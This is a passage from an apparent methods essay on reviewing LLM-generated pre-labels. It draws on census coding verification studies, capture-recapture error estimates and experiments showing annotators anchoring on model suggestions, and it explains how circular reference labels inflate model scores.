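Lyberg describes a 1967 study that measured how well dependent verification had worked in Sweden's 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms that had already been coded and verified. If at least two of them chose the same code, it became the reference, and an expert settled cases where all three differed. The researchers then compared the reference with the original code and with the code after verification.

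Lyberg gives full counts for two variables in one part of the sample. The first, a person's relationship to the head of the household, had a one-digit code on which the skilled coders almost always agreed. Verification reduced the original coders' errors on this variable from 19 to 9 in 1,147 cases, a reduction of 53%. The second, industry, had a three-digit code on which all three skilled coders agreed only 86% of the time. Verification reduced these errors from 80 to 53 in 548 cases, a reduction of 34%.

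These reductions are net of any correct codes that the verifiers made wrong, and they don't count wrong codes replaced with other wrong ones, so the verifiers may have noticed somewhat more errors than the figures suggest. Some of the codes counted as errors matched the choice of one of the three skilled coders, and Lyberg thinks the study probably exaggerates how ineffective the verifiers were. The easy variable had only 19 errors, so the gap between 53% and 34% could be due to chance. But verification did not come close to removing all the errors on any variable, and Statistics Sweden often used the rule of thumb that verifiers leave 50% of wrong codes unchanged.

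American results were similar or worse. In *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, Harris describes how the National Center for Health Statistics checked its coding up to the early 1980s. Studies there and at the Census Bureau had found that dependent verifiers were biased towards the original coder's work. They sometimes accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes but almost never changed a correct one. A reviewer like that would leave 539 errors in the running example and accept 98.8% of the labels, making the model look more accurate than it is because every missed error counts as agreement.

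The verifiers' reluctance to change anything at least kept o near zero, so their work rarely made the data worse. Experiments with AI suggestions can test whether people defer to an LLM in the same way.

Missed errors do more damage when a check decides whether to accept a whole batch. The Center's coders worked in batches (about 2,500 to 3,000 records for deaths), and a verifier checked a sample from each. If the sample contained too many errors, the coders had to redo the batch. Harris plots the chance of acceptance under a plan that samples 90 items and allows up to seven errors. When 14% of the codes are wrong, a verifier who catches every error accepts the batch 5.3% of the time. A verifier who misses half the errors accepts it 70.6% of the time, because the batch appears to have an error rate of only 7%. The chances of acceptance hardly differ at error rates up to 4%, so dependent verification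 is least reliable for batches with many errors. A team would have the same problem if it approved each new prompt by having someone look over a sample of its labels and count the corrections.

### Two people review the same pre-labels

Suppose a second reviewer checks the same 20,000 pre-labels without seeing the first reviewer's changes. Suppose also that each reviewer independently catches half of the 770 errors and that neither makes a correct label wrong. The errors then split into four groups of about 193: those caught by both reviewers, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

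The reviewers disagree on 385 conversations and agree on the other 98.1%. Kappa between their finished labels is 0.83, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Yet both reviewers missed about 193 errors, and comparing their labels can't reveal these because the reviewers agree on them.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how the team settles disagreements. Suppose each reviewer also changes 1% of the correct labels to wrong ones. One reviewer working alone would then leave 577 errors. If the team changes a label whenever either reviewer objects, 575 errors remain, because the second reviewer introduces about as many errors as they fix. If it changes a label only when both object, 579 remain. If a third person reviews the 766 disagreements and settles them all correctly, 194 remain. At these rates, adding a second reviewer barely changes the number of errors unless someone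 adjudicates the disagreements.

Two reviewers do make it possible to estimate how many errors there were in total, by a method from the study of animal populations. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and note that it suits any search by two or more people for a finite number of things. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors that the two reviewers found and m is the number that both found, then

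estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The method uses the errors the second reviewer found to test the first reviewer. If the first reviewer also found half of them, the first reviewer probably detects about 50% of all errors, so the true total is about twice the number that reviewer found. In the running example, the estimate is 385 × 385 / 192.5 = 770, which equals the true total. Together the reviewers found 577 or 578 different errors, so the team can estimate that about 193 remain, even without reference labels.

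This capture–recapture estimate requires a record of who changed which item. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for cases where the number of defects found by both inspectors is unknown, but according to the paper, capture–recapture should be more precise when that number is available. Annotation software can store the record with no extra work, so the team should keep each reviewer's changes separately instead of saving only the final label.

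The method also assumes that every change is a real correction. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016), which estimates undetected errors in datasets, explicitly assumes that workers may miss an error but never mark a clean record as wrong. If each reviewer in the running example wrongly changes 1% of the correct labels and the team counts every change as an error found, the estimate rises from 770 to about 1,714. Someone therefore has to adjudicate the changes before the team calculates the estimate.

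A more serious failure occurs when both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose half of the 770 errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing each easy error and a 10% chance of noticing each hard one. Each reviewer still finds 385 errors, but both now find about 316 of the same ones.

| | Misses unrelated | Some errors hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each reviewer finds | 385 | 385 |
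| Errors both find | 193 | 316 |
| Agreement between reviewers | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| Estimated total errors | 770 | 470 |
| Estimated errors still undetected | 193 | 15 |
| Errors actually undetected | 193 | 316 |

The reviewers agree more often, so the estimate is more reassuring even though more errors remain. If two reviewers find exactly the same 385 errors, the estimate is 385, and the team concludes that nothing is left. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer is good at spotting medical harm and the other financial harm, because they will find few of the same errors. But both reviewers see the same pre-label, and a wrong label that seems plausible to one will often seem plausible to the other, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. The formula also has problems with small numbers. Webster and Kemp confirm that widely used versions often give totals that are too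 small, and they found substantial errors in some published applications.

Few projects can afford two complete reviews. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* adapts the idea to many workers who each see only some of the records, using a method for estimating how many species live in an area. As the workers continue, more of the errors they report have already been reported by someone else, and how quickly new errors become rarer indicates how many remain. The estimate still misses errors that nobody can see.

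### Coding without seeing the label

Independent coding keeps the first label from influencing the second. A computer compares the finished labels, and a rule determines which one stands. Keeping clerks independent used to be a nuisance, but now it only requires hiding a field in the software. Lyberg lists three older methods, which were masking each code before the next person saw the form, copying the forms, and having people write their codes on separate sheets.

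Harris describes two versions that the National Center for Health Statistics used. In the three-way system, one coder coded a whole batch and two others independently coded the same sample from it. A code counted as correct if at least two of the three coders agreed on it, and each coder's error rate was calculated on that basis. In the two-way system, which the Center introduced in 1982 for its three main medical coding operations, two people coded the sample and a third stepped in only when they disagreed. Lyberg notes that the American and Swedish censuses of 1970 had already used this sequence, since a third coder cannot change the result when the first two agree.

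The evidence for trusting such majorities comes from the coding of death certificates in *A methodological study of quality control procedures for mortality medical coding* (Harris and French, 1980). All three coders chose the same code in 90.3% of cases, and that code was correct 98.5% of the time. When only two agreed, the majority code was correct slightly less than 80% of the time. Overall, the majority was right in about 97% of cases.

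Harris expects the two-way system to do about as well. When two of three coders agree, a random pair of them agrees a third of the time, so two coders would agree on over 93% of the codes. If the adjudicator is right on 80% of the rest, accuracy would again be about 97%. This projection from the three-way data depends on the adjudicator doing as well on disputed codes as the earlier majorities did.

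Independent coders can agree on a wrong code. Lyberg cites tests of occupation coding in which an expert judged that 0.7% to 1.8% of the agreed codes were incorrect. In an example from death certificates, the instructions give code 111 for one diagnosis, but a later line says to use 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop at the first line outvote the one who read on, and the system counts the careful coder's code as an error. American health officials tested whether poor coders lowered good coders' results in this way and rejected the idea, though Lyberg thinks it must happen occasionally. A model and a hurried person could easily miss the same exception in a codebook.

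The safety team also has less protection against matching errors than the medical coders did, because it chooses between only two categories. Two wrong labels will therefore always match, whereas two people who make unrelated mistakes will rarely choose the same wrong code from hundreds.

Suppose that, in the running example, one person labels all 20,000 conversations without seeing the model's labels, gets 4% of them wrong, and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's. The person and the model are both wrong on only 31 conversations, and they disagree on 1,508. If an adjudicator settles every disagreement correctly, only those 31 errors remain, compared with 385 after the dependent review. But disputed conversations are likely to be hard. If the adjudicator gets 80% of them right, as the two-of-three majorities did, about 330 errors remain, which is only slightly better than the result from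 one reviewer who saw the model's labels and never changed a correct label to a wrong one.

The larger gain is in measurement. The raw disagreement rate of 7.5% overstates the model's error rate because it includes the person's mistakes. Correct adjudication attributes 739 of the errors to the model, which is 3.7% of conversations and close to the true rate of 3.85%. The dependent review found a rate of 1.9%.

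#### Partial overlap

Measuring agreement between people requires labels from more than one person, but having two people label everything doubles the work. A common compromise is to give each annotator some items of their own and some they share. In the running example, two people could each code 9,000 conversations alone and 2,000 in common. That takes 22,000 labels instead of 40,000, and the shared 2,000 provide a full table of counts for the two people. The team should draw the shared items at random and not tell annotators which ones they are, because people may take more care when they know someone will compare their answers.

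Annotators can also be given overlapping items when the pre-labels are visible. For *MuISQA*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had an LLM extract answers to scientific questions from articles, then asked five annotators to check them. Each reviewed 200 questions, 100 of which overlapped with other annotators' work. The team accepted single reviews unchanged, and cross-checked and merged the overlapping ones. The same design can be used when the task is sorting items into categories, but it has two limits. Agreement on the overlap measures only how consistently people react to the same suggestion. And because only the shared items are cross-checked, their final versions are likely to be better than the rest of the dataset, so an error estimate for the whole dataset has to use the reviews from before merging.

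The capture–recapture estimate of total errors is rough when the reviewers find few errors in common. In the running example, 2,000 visible pre-labels would contain about 77 errors. If two reviewers each caught half of them, they would have about 19 in common. Even if their misses were unrelated, the 95% interval for the estimated total would run from roughly 60 to 95.

### Judging first and seeing the label afterwards

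A fourth design is meant to keep the annotator's judgement independent while still making use of what the model noticed. The annotator labels the item, and the software shows the model's answer only after recording that label. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used this order in *WhoSaidIt*, at the language-learning company Duolingo, to decide what short sentences in eleven languages reveal about their speaker, such as whether the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian. They chose it to limit anchoring.

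One trained annotator per language labelled every sentence in the re-annotated set. A senior expert then audited random items and reviewed selected disagreements between the model and the annotator. When a case stayed ambiguous, the annotator's original label stood unless there was clear evidence for changing it. Dependent verification, by contrast, in practice favours the existing label over the judgement of the person checking it.

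Gao and colleagues found that the model could catch attributes that people had missed. They compared the labels from earlier, routine annotation with the final labels. When the routine annotators assigned an attribute, they were right more than 90% of the time for eight of the nine attributes, but they often found only about half of the sentences that qualified. One they missed was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

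The one-half figure probably overstates how much people miss in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately sampled about two cases where the model disagreed with the earlier labels for every case where it agreed. They had also rewritten the definitions since the earlier labeling, so some of the apparent omissions were correct under the old rules. The study had one annotator per language, so it couldn't measure how well people agree with each other, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

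In the running example, the person who gets 4% of labels wrong starts with 800 errors. The model is right on 769 of the 1,508 disagreements and the person on the other 739. If seeing the model's label leads the person to fix half of the 769 and abandon a tenth of the 739, about 490 errors remain: 385 mistakes left unfixed, 74 correct labels abandoned, and 31 mistakes that the model shares, which its label can't reveal. That is well below 800, but above the 385 left by the reviewer who saw the labels from the start and never spoiled a correct one. Where the model is already as accurate as the annotators, the reason to have them judge first is to let the team measure more. The first labels support every calculation that independent coding does, and comparing them with the final labels shows how often the model's label changed someone's mind, and in which direction. The team loses both if the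 software overwrites the first label.

### What each design costs and when to show the label

In the small trial in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, hiding the model's labels made the work take about 50% longer. If that ratio holds and independent coding takes two minutes per conversation, reviewing a visible label takes about 80 seconds. The table applies those times to the 20,000 conversations and leaves out adjudication.

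| Design | Labelling time | Errors it removes | What the team can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reviews visible pre-labels | 445 hours | Those the reviewer notices | How often the reviewer changes a label, but not the model's accuracy |
| Two people review the same visible pre-labels | 890 hours | Those either reviewer notices, if someone adjudicates | Agreement between reviewers, and total errors if their misses are unrelated |
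| One person codes independently | 667 hours | Those the person and the model don't share, if adjudication is correct | Agreement with the model, and its error rate after adjudication |
| Two people code independently, full overlap | 1,333 hours | Those that neither all three labels nor the adjudicator get wrong | The same, plus agreement between people and each person's error rate |
| Two people code independently, 2,000 items shared | 733 hours | About the same as one person coding independently | Agreement between people, from the shared items only |
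| One person judges first, then sees the pre-label | 667 hours, plus second looks at 1,508 items | Some of the person's own mistakes | The same as one person coding independently, plus how often the pre-label changes a judgement |

Cost is a good reason to use dependent verification. Lyberg cites earlier work that describes it as quick, inexpensive and easy to fit into production, and concedes that independent verification is none of these. Statistics Sweden could not afford to use independent verification throughout the 1970 census. Feedback also comes sooner when the reviewer can see the label. Independent verification tends to be late in detecting that a coder is getting worse, while a person reading an LLM's labels may notice a broken prompt within the first hour.

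Independent review can also be done with fewer resources, but it can then let more bad batches through. The National Center for Health Statistics cut the resources it spent on checking medical coding by 75% when it moved from three coders to two and drew smaller samples. For death records, the chance of accepting a batch with 10% errors rose from almost zero under the old sampling plan to 30% under the smaller one.

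Harris reports that dependent verification, in which the reviewer sees the existing code, works better on codes that need little judgement, such as sex, age and place of birth, than on medical coding, which takes extensive training. A reviewer can easily spot a form marked "female" that was coded "male". Judging whether a conversation contains harmful advice is more like medical coding.

An accurate model strengthens the case further. Lyberg imagines two groups of coders, one with an error rate of 10% and the other with 20%, and verifiers who catch half the errors whichever group they come from. Offices usually had the weaker group code and the better group verify, which leaves 10% of the codes wrong. Swapping the groups leaves 5% wrong. Managers resisted the swap, although the Swedish evaluations suggested that the share of errors caught was fairly stable. By the same logic, a model that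 makes fewer errors than the available annotators should label first, provided that the annotators keep their overcorrection rate below the break-even point.

The reviewer's acceptance rate still doesn't measure accuracy. To estimate accuracy, the safety team can have someone code a random audit sample without seeing the model's labels, while the people who produce the finished data continue to see them. A more precise estimate requires a larger sample. Projects often skip this step. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed publications that introduced datasets and found that only 18% of those with human annotation reported an error rate. For one dataset of relations between entities in text, crowd workers had validated a quarter of the annotations, but later work found significantly more errors than that check had suggested.

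## How seeing the model's label changes human judgement

Clerks checking census codes assigned by other people let half of the wrong ones stand, so anchoring predates LLMs and can happen whoever made the suggestion. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to rely too heavily on a suggestion because a machine produced it. Telling annotators where a label came from might weaken automation bias but would do little to reduce anchoring.

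Beck and colleagues draw on survey research to give four reasons why a reviewer might accept a wrong answer. Accepting usually takes less effort than correcting. Reviewers can rely on a first impression of the source instead of checking each item. People go along with a source they like or trust. They also expect a system's output to follow some logic, even where it is wrong. Measuring how much these effects matter for LLM labels requires comparing people who see the labels with people who don't.

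### The same quotes with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara made that comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), using 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. The codebook had 20 labels, including "mistrust or skepticism" as a reason for vaccine hesitancy, and a quote could receive several. Five crowd workers labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

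One group saw no suggestions. A second saw a list of GPT-4's labels under the quote, headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth group opened a form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. The researchers repeated the plain list with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, coded with a 41-label codebook. The figures here come from the preprint, which lists 410 annotators, while the published abstract by Schroeder and colleagues lists 350.

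The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the New York annotators also chose.

| How many annotators had to choose the label | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Highlighting the labels in advance produced the highest rate of unanimity, 38%. At the usual threshold of three annotators, all three displays gave similar results. Telling people that the tags came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them. These results fit anchoring better than automation bias, although workers who saw the unattributed list may have guessed where it came from.

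The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. Without them, annotators identified "basing decisions on data" 4 times in 200 quotes, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. When they saw GPT-4's list, they identified it 19 times, and it tied for second. A health department could plan a campaign around that motive or ignore it, depending on which set of human-approved labels it used.

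Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 54 seconds per quote without them, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and about 78 with a list. The assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for some of the extra time. Highlighted labels would have saved time only if that question took more than 12 seconds.

People who saw suggestions said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. But they failed the comprehension checks about as often as everyone else (11.6% overall). Those checks used only quotes that nearly everyone had agreed on in a pilot, so they could detect inattention but not a subtle loss of judgement. Higher confidence is therefore weak evidence that the assisted labels were better.

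### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to grade the models. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of right labels that it finds, also called sensitivity). For a single yes-or-no label, F1 equals positive agreement. Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Llama's corresponding scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

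GPT-4's labels were identical in both calculations. The score rose because the reference labels changed, and the second set came from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The rise was largest where the model and unaided people had disagreed most. For "health education and support", the score went from 0.20 to 0.76. For "discussion of post-pandemic future", it stayed at 0.81 because the model and unaided people already mostly agreed.

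The running example shows how the circularity inflates a model's scores. Against the true labels, the safety team's model has an F1 of 0.68 and a sensitivity of 80%. Suppose a reviewer who sees the pre-labels catches half of the 570 false flags and half of the 200 misses, and never changes a correct label. The finished data then mark 1,185 conversations as harmful, and the model had flagged 1,085 of them. Against these labels, its F1 is 0.85 and its sensitivity is 92%, because every error the reviewer missed counts as correct.

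The damage is worse when the team compares models. A second model could have the same 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity as the first but make unrelated mistakes. Its true F1 would also be 0.68, but it would score only 0.57 against the reviewed labels, because the reviewer left in 285 of the first model's false flags and the second model is marked wrong for not repeating them. The team would see a gap of 0.28 between two equally good models and keep the one that supplied the pre-labels.

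Testing a model against labels that people made by reviewing its pre-labels is not a sound method, as Schroeder and colleagues say. It happens by accident when a project has people review pre-labels to produce its data and later uses that data as a benchmark because people checked it.

### Which wrong suggestions people notice

The New York quotes have no agreed right answers, so it was impossible to count how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong. Beck and colleagues chose a task with answers that could be checked. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against ten tables from company reports. Each screen gave a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had written the values themselves and included kinds of errors that LLMs had made on the same task. The first three screens served as a treatment, and only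 the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven showed wrong values.

Participants caught 82% of misspelt values, such as a number with two digits swapped. They caught about 77% of values that were in the table but belonged to another year or emissions category. They caught 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

The safety team's reviewer would miss 139 of the model's 770 errors at the first of these detection rates and 531 at the last. The lower detection rate is probably more relevant here, because mistakes about harmful advice are mostly mistakes about what the codebook means. But the experiment used only ten tables, so each percentage depends on very few items.

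People can miss a wrong pre-label because they don't understand the task, rather than because they defer to the model. One table, from BlackBerry, came with a correct value, but recognising it as correct required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Participants who didn't understand the rules accepted a wrong value and rejected a right one. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without pre-labels, so we can't tell from their data which mistakes came from the suggestion and which from the difficulty of the table.

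#### Attitudes, bonuses and early errors

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct ones. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers could not randomly assign attitudes, so something else about sceptical people could explain the pattern.

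Sceptical reviewers' advantage also depends on how many pre-labels are wrong, and more than half of those scored were. Suppose a trusting reviewer catches 50% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct labels, while a sceptic catches 70% and wrongly changes 3%. If four in seven pre-labels are wrong, the sceptic's final error rate is 18% and the trusting reviewer's is 29%. In the running example, where under 4% of pre-labels are wrong, the sceptic leaves 808 errors and the trusting reviewer 577. This result therefore doesn't give a team with an accurate model a reason to recruit sceptics.

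Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too unlikely, or people may already have been doing their best on a task that was too hard for them.

The first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no difference to how they judged the next seven, which is evidence against the idea that reviewers form a view of the model within the first few items and stop checking. It doesn't show what happens after a reviewer has seen hundreds of correct labels in a row, as usually happens with a good model.

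#### Requiring a corrected value

When participants rejected a value, some only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. According to the study's abstract, requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more inclined to accept wrong suggestions. But raw accuracy was slightly higher in the group that had to supply a value, at 68% against 66%, and the regression showed no difference in accuracy. That group let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

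When the model is accurate, the second effect could easily be larger. The running example has 25 correct pre-labels for every wrong one, so a requirement that lowered the reviewer's detection rate by five percentage points would still reduce total errors if it also lowered overcorrection by more than 0.2 points. Asking for a reason or a replacement label may therefore be worthwhile even if it discourages corrections, and a team can find out by testing review with and without the requirement on items with known answers.

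### Experts and repeated annotation

Experts also agree more with a model when they see its suggestions, though crowd workers on short tasks may be easier to sway. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four experts in international policy assigned 20 topics to the paragraphs of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it rose for every expert and on every transcript. GPT-4's apparent precision rose from 44% to 71%, the same inflation as in the New York data.

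Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value for this difference, but their test treats each paragraph as independent evidence, although only four people labelled them. The consistency across experts is more persuasive. The experts thought aloud as they worked, and the notes show that those given suggestions questioned GPT-4's broad labels at first, then grew more comfortable with them.

The model had influenced the experts even before they began to assign topics. Two experts had drawn up a list of topics from the interviews unaided, and two had done so after seeing GPT-4's list. The unaided pair ended with 27 topics and the other pair with 12, most of them from GPT-4's list. When all four met to agree on a final 20, they kept five topics that GPT-4 had missed, including policing and surveillance. Pre-labels can only use categories in the codebook, so later checking would not have corrected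 an omission at this stage.

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same people label social media comments about the housing market in two rounds, first unaided and then with an LLM's pre-labels. The labels covered how concerned each commenter was and what they blamed for high prices. In the second round, the annotators agreed with each other much more, and there were significant changes in how often labels appeared and which ones appeared together. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, so a change in the comments is unlikely to explain the result.

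Practice might explain some of the convergence, since people often agree more the second time they do a task. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators' scores correlated poorly at first, but the correlation rose to 0.678 when they scored 250 texts again. The more they had disagreed at first, the more their scores moved. The housing study could have measured how much of the convergence came from the pre-labels by having a second group do both rounds unaided.

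The trial in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* points the other way. Hiding the model's labels made the work take about 50% longer but lowered agreement only slightly. However, the trial was tiny, and the paper gives no exact figure for agreement without the labels. The annotators also worked with visible labels first, so they already knew how the model tended to label before its labels were hidden.

The trial also measured agreement, which can stay the same even when the labels change. The annotators had no definitions and judged by intuition whether a text seemed sad, funny or political. On such questions, the model may have suggested the labels they would have chosen anyway, so seeing its suggestions would have changed little. The result is a reason to expect the effect to vary between tasks, but it is weak evidence that the effect will be small on a new one.

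#### Where suggestions save time

Choi's experts worked at 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, a far bigger gain than anyone else reports. That average leaves out one expert, whom interruptions had slowed. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts adopted 60% of the details an AI had extracted from texts, and that extraction took 25% less time, whereas the New York annotators saved no time.

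The difference probably comes from what work the suggestion replaces. An expert with a long transcript has to find the relevant passages and choose among 20 topics, and a highlighted draft removes much of that work. A crowd worker with a quote of about 600 characters and seven questions still has to read the quote and answer the questions, and a list of suggestions adds to the reading. Annotators also save time when they accept suggestions quickly, whether or not they check them carefully, so a large gain in speed is a reason to look at the detection rate.

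### When following a suggestion is learning

None of these results proves that the assisted labels were worse. The New York crowd workers were new to the 20-label codebook, and their agreement was low to moderate before they saw any suggestions. Someone reading a quote about infection rates may not remember that "basing decisions on data" is an option. If GPT-4's list reminds them, the rise from 4 to 19 occurrences is partly a correction.

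GPT-4's labels matched Llama's (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's labels matched those of the unaided crowd. The models may have applied the codebook more accurately than the crowd did, or both may have applied it in a way that the community workers who wrote it never intended. Labels from those community workers could have settled which, as could comparing the aided annotators' labels with Llama's instead of GPT-4's. If GPT-4's suggestions moved annotators towards the right answer, their labels should also match Llama's better than the unaided labels do. The gain should be mostly confined to GPT-4 if annotators were just following its suggestions.

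Agreement figures alone can't show whether annotators are learning from the model's labels or anchoring on them. The person in the earlier example labels all 20,000 conversations, gets 4% wrong and then sees the model's answers. They disagree with the model on 1,508 conversations, and the model is right on 769 of those. The table compares two ways the person could respond to these disagreements.

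| | Switches when the model is right | Switches when the model is wrong | Agreement with the model afterwards | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs each suggestion | 50% of 769 | 10% of 739 | 94.8% | 490 |
| Drifts towards the model | 30% of 769 | 30% of 739 | 94.7% | 791 |

Both annotators start at 92.5% agreement and 800 errors. The first has learned a good deal from the model, while the second has given up about as many right answers as wrong ones. A report that listed only agreement would not show this difference.

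To tell them apart, we can check whether annotators accept right suggestions more readily than wrong ones, which requires some items with known answers. By this standard, participants in Beck's experiment used the suggestions sensibly when the evidence was on the screen, rejecting most of the misspelt and misplaced values. On the tables that required the accounting rules, they did no better than guessing. An annotator who can point to the sentence or rule that changed their mind is also more likely to have learned something, but lasting improvement on new items without suggestions would be stronger evidence of learning.

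Opinions and interpretations may have no known answers to test against. A team that wants the most defensible reading of a housing comment could reasonably welcome a suggestion that an annotator endorses after reflection. But if the team wants to know how differently people read the comment, it loses data whenever a suggestion brings their readings closer together, even if every annotator is content with the result. Francis and colleagues have this second purpose in mind when they call the convergence an erosion of human subjectivity. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, by Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, describes a protocol for labelling ambiguous video that separately measures the cost of the work, agreement between annotators and the edits they make.

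### Attempts to reduce anchoring

The easiest remedy is to warn annotators about anchoring. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested a warning with six analysts who assigned 13 topics to improvement plans written by school principals. Agreement with the model was 55% when the analysts worked without an LLM's suggestions, 73% when they saw the suggestions, and 71% when they were also explicitly told to be sceptical because of anchoring. Kappa between analysts was 0.57, 0.71 and 0.69 respectively.

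The warning therefore removed almost none of the effect, but the test was weak. Everyone worked without suggestions first and with the warning last, so they were already used to the model's labels when they were warned. Six analysts are also too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Akter and colleagues found no significant change in how often analysts assigned each topic, and conclude that anchoring may not alter the final set of topics. Their data support this conclusion only weakly, because the study could have missed large changes. Unaided analysts found "academic assessments" in about 20% of the passages, and the standard error on the difference was 7 percentage points, so the study could only detect a change of about 13 points or more.

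In the first stage of the same study, where the analysts drew up the list of topics, discussion helped more than the warning. After comparing their lists, the six analysts agreed on 13 topics, including five, such as attendance, that the model had not proposed. They also dropped two of the model's topics as too broad. But two of the six had worked without any suggestions, and their list was part of the discussion. A group in which everyone has seen the same pre-labels might have nobody to raise what the model missed.

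Telling annotators that a suggestion came from an AI didn't noticeably change how they used it, and neither a bonus nor an early run of errors made them more accurate. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether pre-labels are right and another correct the ones it rejects, so that rejecting a label creates no extra work for the first group. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence or several alternatives instead of one set of labels. Neither team tested its proposal.

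Having annotators judge before they see the model's label is better supported, although the label can still anchor them when they take a second look. Where that is too expensive, the safety team could hide the pre-labels on a random 400 of the 20,000 conversations and mix those conversations into the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers call 5% of those harmful but 6.5% of the rest, the visible labels are probably affecting their judgement, although with only 400 conversations this gap could also be chance. A much more sensitive test would be to compare the reviewers' answers on those 400 with the model's labels, conversation by conversation, and adjudicate the differences.

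## Testing whether a model labels as well as another person

The safety team may want the model to replace one of its annotators instead of having people review every pre-label. To find out whether the model is good enough, the team needs several people to label the same sample without seeing the model's labels. Projects usually then treat the model as one more annotator if it agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other.

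### Agreement with people and agreement between people

Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, made this comparison for advertisements on the British car-sales site Autotrader. For each phrase from an advertisement, an annotator chose the matching entries from about 16 candidates in the manufacturer's list of features for that car. Kappa was 0.682 between Gemini 3.6 Flash and people, and 0.641 between people. The model then labelled another 9,627 phrases on its own.

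The model's kappa covers 1,301 phrases, while the human kappa, with a 95% interval of 0.549 to 0.725, covers only the 108 that two people had both labelled. If those 108 were harder than average, that alone would make people look worse than the model. Ventirozos and colleagues point out this mismatch and claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional annotator. The model had also labelled those 108 phrases, so a comparison on them alone would have been fairer.

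Two other choices may have favoured the model. An LLM helped rank the candidates people chose from, and the team developed the prompt on the same 1,301 phrases it used to measure agreement. The second probably mattered little, because kappa over all 5,440 human-labelled records was 0.687.

The team also used the model to screen annotators. They removed two whose kappas with the model were 0.03 and 0.23, and replaced their labels with the model's. A manual review found that both had misread the task, and the change affected only 30 records. On a larger scale this would be circular, because removing the people who disagree most with a model always raises its agreement with the rest.

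In *Essential-Web v1.0*, six people labelled web pages by subject, document type, depth of reasoning and education level, in two groups of three with 575 pages each. Averaged over the four labels, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between people in the same group, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between people and two models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Every person agreed more with each model than with either of the other two people in their group. The project took this as a reason to use LLMs instead of people as its reference annotators.

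A labeller that makes fewer random mistakes will produce this pattern. Suppose two categories are equally common, each person is right with probability p, the model is right with probability q, and all mistakes are unrelated. Then

kappa between two people = (2p − 1)²

kappa between a person and the model = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If people are right 80% of the time and the model 95%, kappa is 0.36 between people and 0.54 between a person and the model. The Essential-Web figures roughly fit this explanation. Average kappa was 0.46 between people and 0.81 between the two models. If all mistakes were unrelated, kappa between people and models would be about 0.61 (the square root of 0.46 × 0.81). The actual average was 0.64.

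However, "right" in this calculation only means matching what the labellers have in common, which may be a mistake. Suppose again that the codebook leaves out dangerous dieting advice, so that people treat 250 of the 1,000 harmful conversations as harmless. Each person also departs from the codebook at random on 4% of all conversations. A model that follows the codebook perfectly agrees with each person on 96% of conversations, while two people agree on only 92.3%. Yet the model misses a quarter of the harmful conversations because it follows the same incomplete codebook. An expert who labels everything correctly, including the dieting advice, agrees with each person on 94.9%, so this comparison ranks the expert below the model.

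### The alternative annotator test

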